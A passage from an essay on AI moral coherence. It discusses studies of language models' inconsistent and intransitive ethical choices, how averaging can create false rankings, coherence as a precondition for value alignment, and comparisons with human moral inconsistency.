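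They also discovered a danger in averaging, on which Epstein's reply to the situationists depends. When they averaged each model's choices over all its groups, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of the four, that ranking didn't match the one from any single group. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Share of choices favouring the first option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
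|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In group 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In group 2, each of these results is reversed. The average ranks A above B and B above C, although neither group has a consistent order. As Epstein said, averages can reveal a tendency that single acts are too noisy to show. But they can also produce a tendency that is absent from every group, so it is worth checking the groups separately first.

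The models may have done worse because they had to answer without reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models often violated transitivity and other basic rules of rational choice, but did so substantially less when they reasoned for longer.

### Coherence as a precondition

In September 2026, Libert and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from the experiment in which rewording a scenario shifted models' choices by up to 99 percentage points. They conclude that current AI agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can follow human values at all. Although people disagree about which moral standard an AI system should follow, the researchers argue that a system following any standard must give the same verdict when nothing relevant to that standard changes, and a different one when something decisive does. They therefore treat the four qualities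 they scored (stability, decisiveness, orderly change as the stakes rise, and choosing the clearly better option) as conditions any such system must meet. None of the nine models met all four in all three jobs.

The conditions are useful because testers can check most of them without agreeing on the right answer. Testers can also use incoherence to calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose a model judges two wordings of each case, every case has one right answer, and the model gives opposite verdicts in 30 per cent of cases. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 15 per cent of all its verdicts are wrong, even if testers can't tell which.

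But a minimum of 15 per cent is compatible with considerable competence, and the conditions don't all measure competence equally well. In the privacy policy task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer the details, so its choices were perfectly decisive. It often still did so after the company had said that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4's choices varied when either choice was defensible, but it always chose correctly once extra information had settled the matter. Claude scored 0.81 overall on the task and GPT-5.4 scored 0.41. On the sensitivity account, GPT-5.4's pattern looks better, because it responded to the facts that decided the case. Libert and colleagues themselves warn that training models to score well might make them rigid.

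They also leave open what causes the instability. A model may have a moral policy that its sensitivity to wording partly hides, or it may only be reacting to particular wordings. Strengthening the reasons on one side would help distinguish these possibilities, since wording should then have less effect on the answers of a model that has a policy.

An obvious objection is that people are incoherent too. Hartshorne and May's children were, as were the philosophers whose trolley verdicts depended on which case they read first. People also make mistakes much like the models' mistakes on the ladders. In 1998 Christopher Hsee found that people would pay less for a large set of dishes with some broken pieces than for a smaller intact set, although the large set contained all the dishes in the smaller one and several more intact ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they valued the larger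 one slightly more, just as the models nearly always chose the better of two rungs. Nobody has given people Ajayi's ladders, so we don't know whether they would beat 59.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't always favour the models, though, because Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral choices were transitive.

Lazar replies that people's lapses do less damage because other things keep their conduct in line, such as institutions that hold them to account and neighbours who object. He also sees no reason to let human limitations set the standard for machines. These are good reasons to demand more coherence from a model than from a person before relying on it, especially in unfamiliar cases, where an observer has little else to go on. But they don't justify interpreting the same pattern of failures differently in a model. If a child who cheats at games but never steals has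 a narrow honesty, a model that is consistent about animals but erratic about religion may have a narrow competence, provided that it stays consistent in separating cases about animals.
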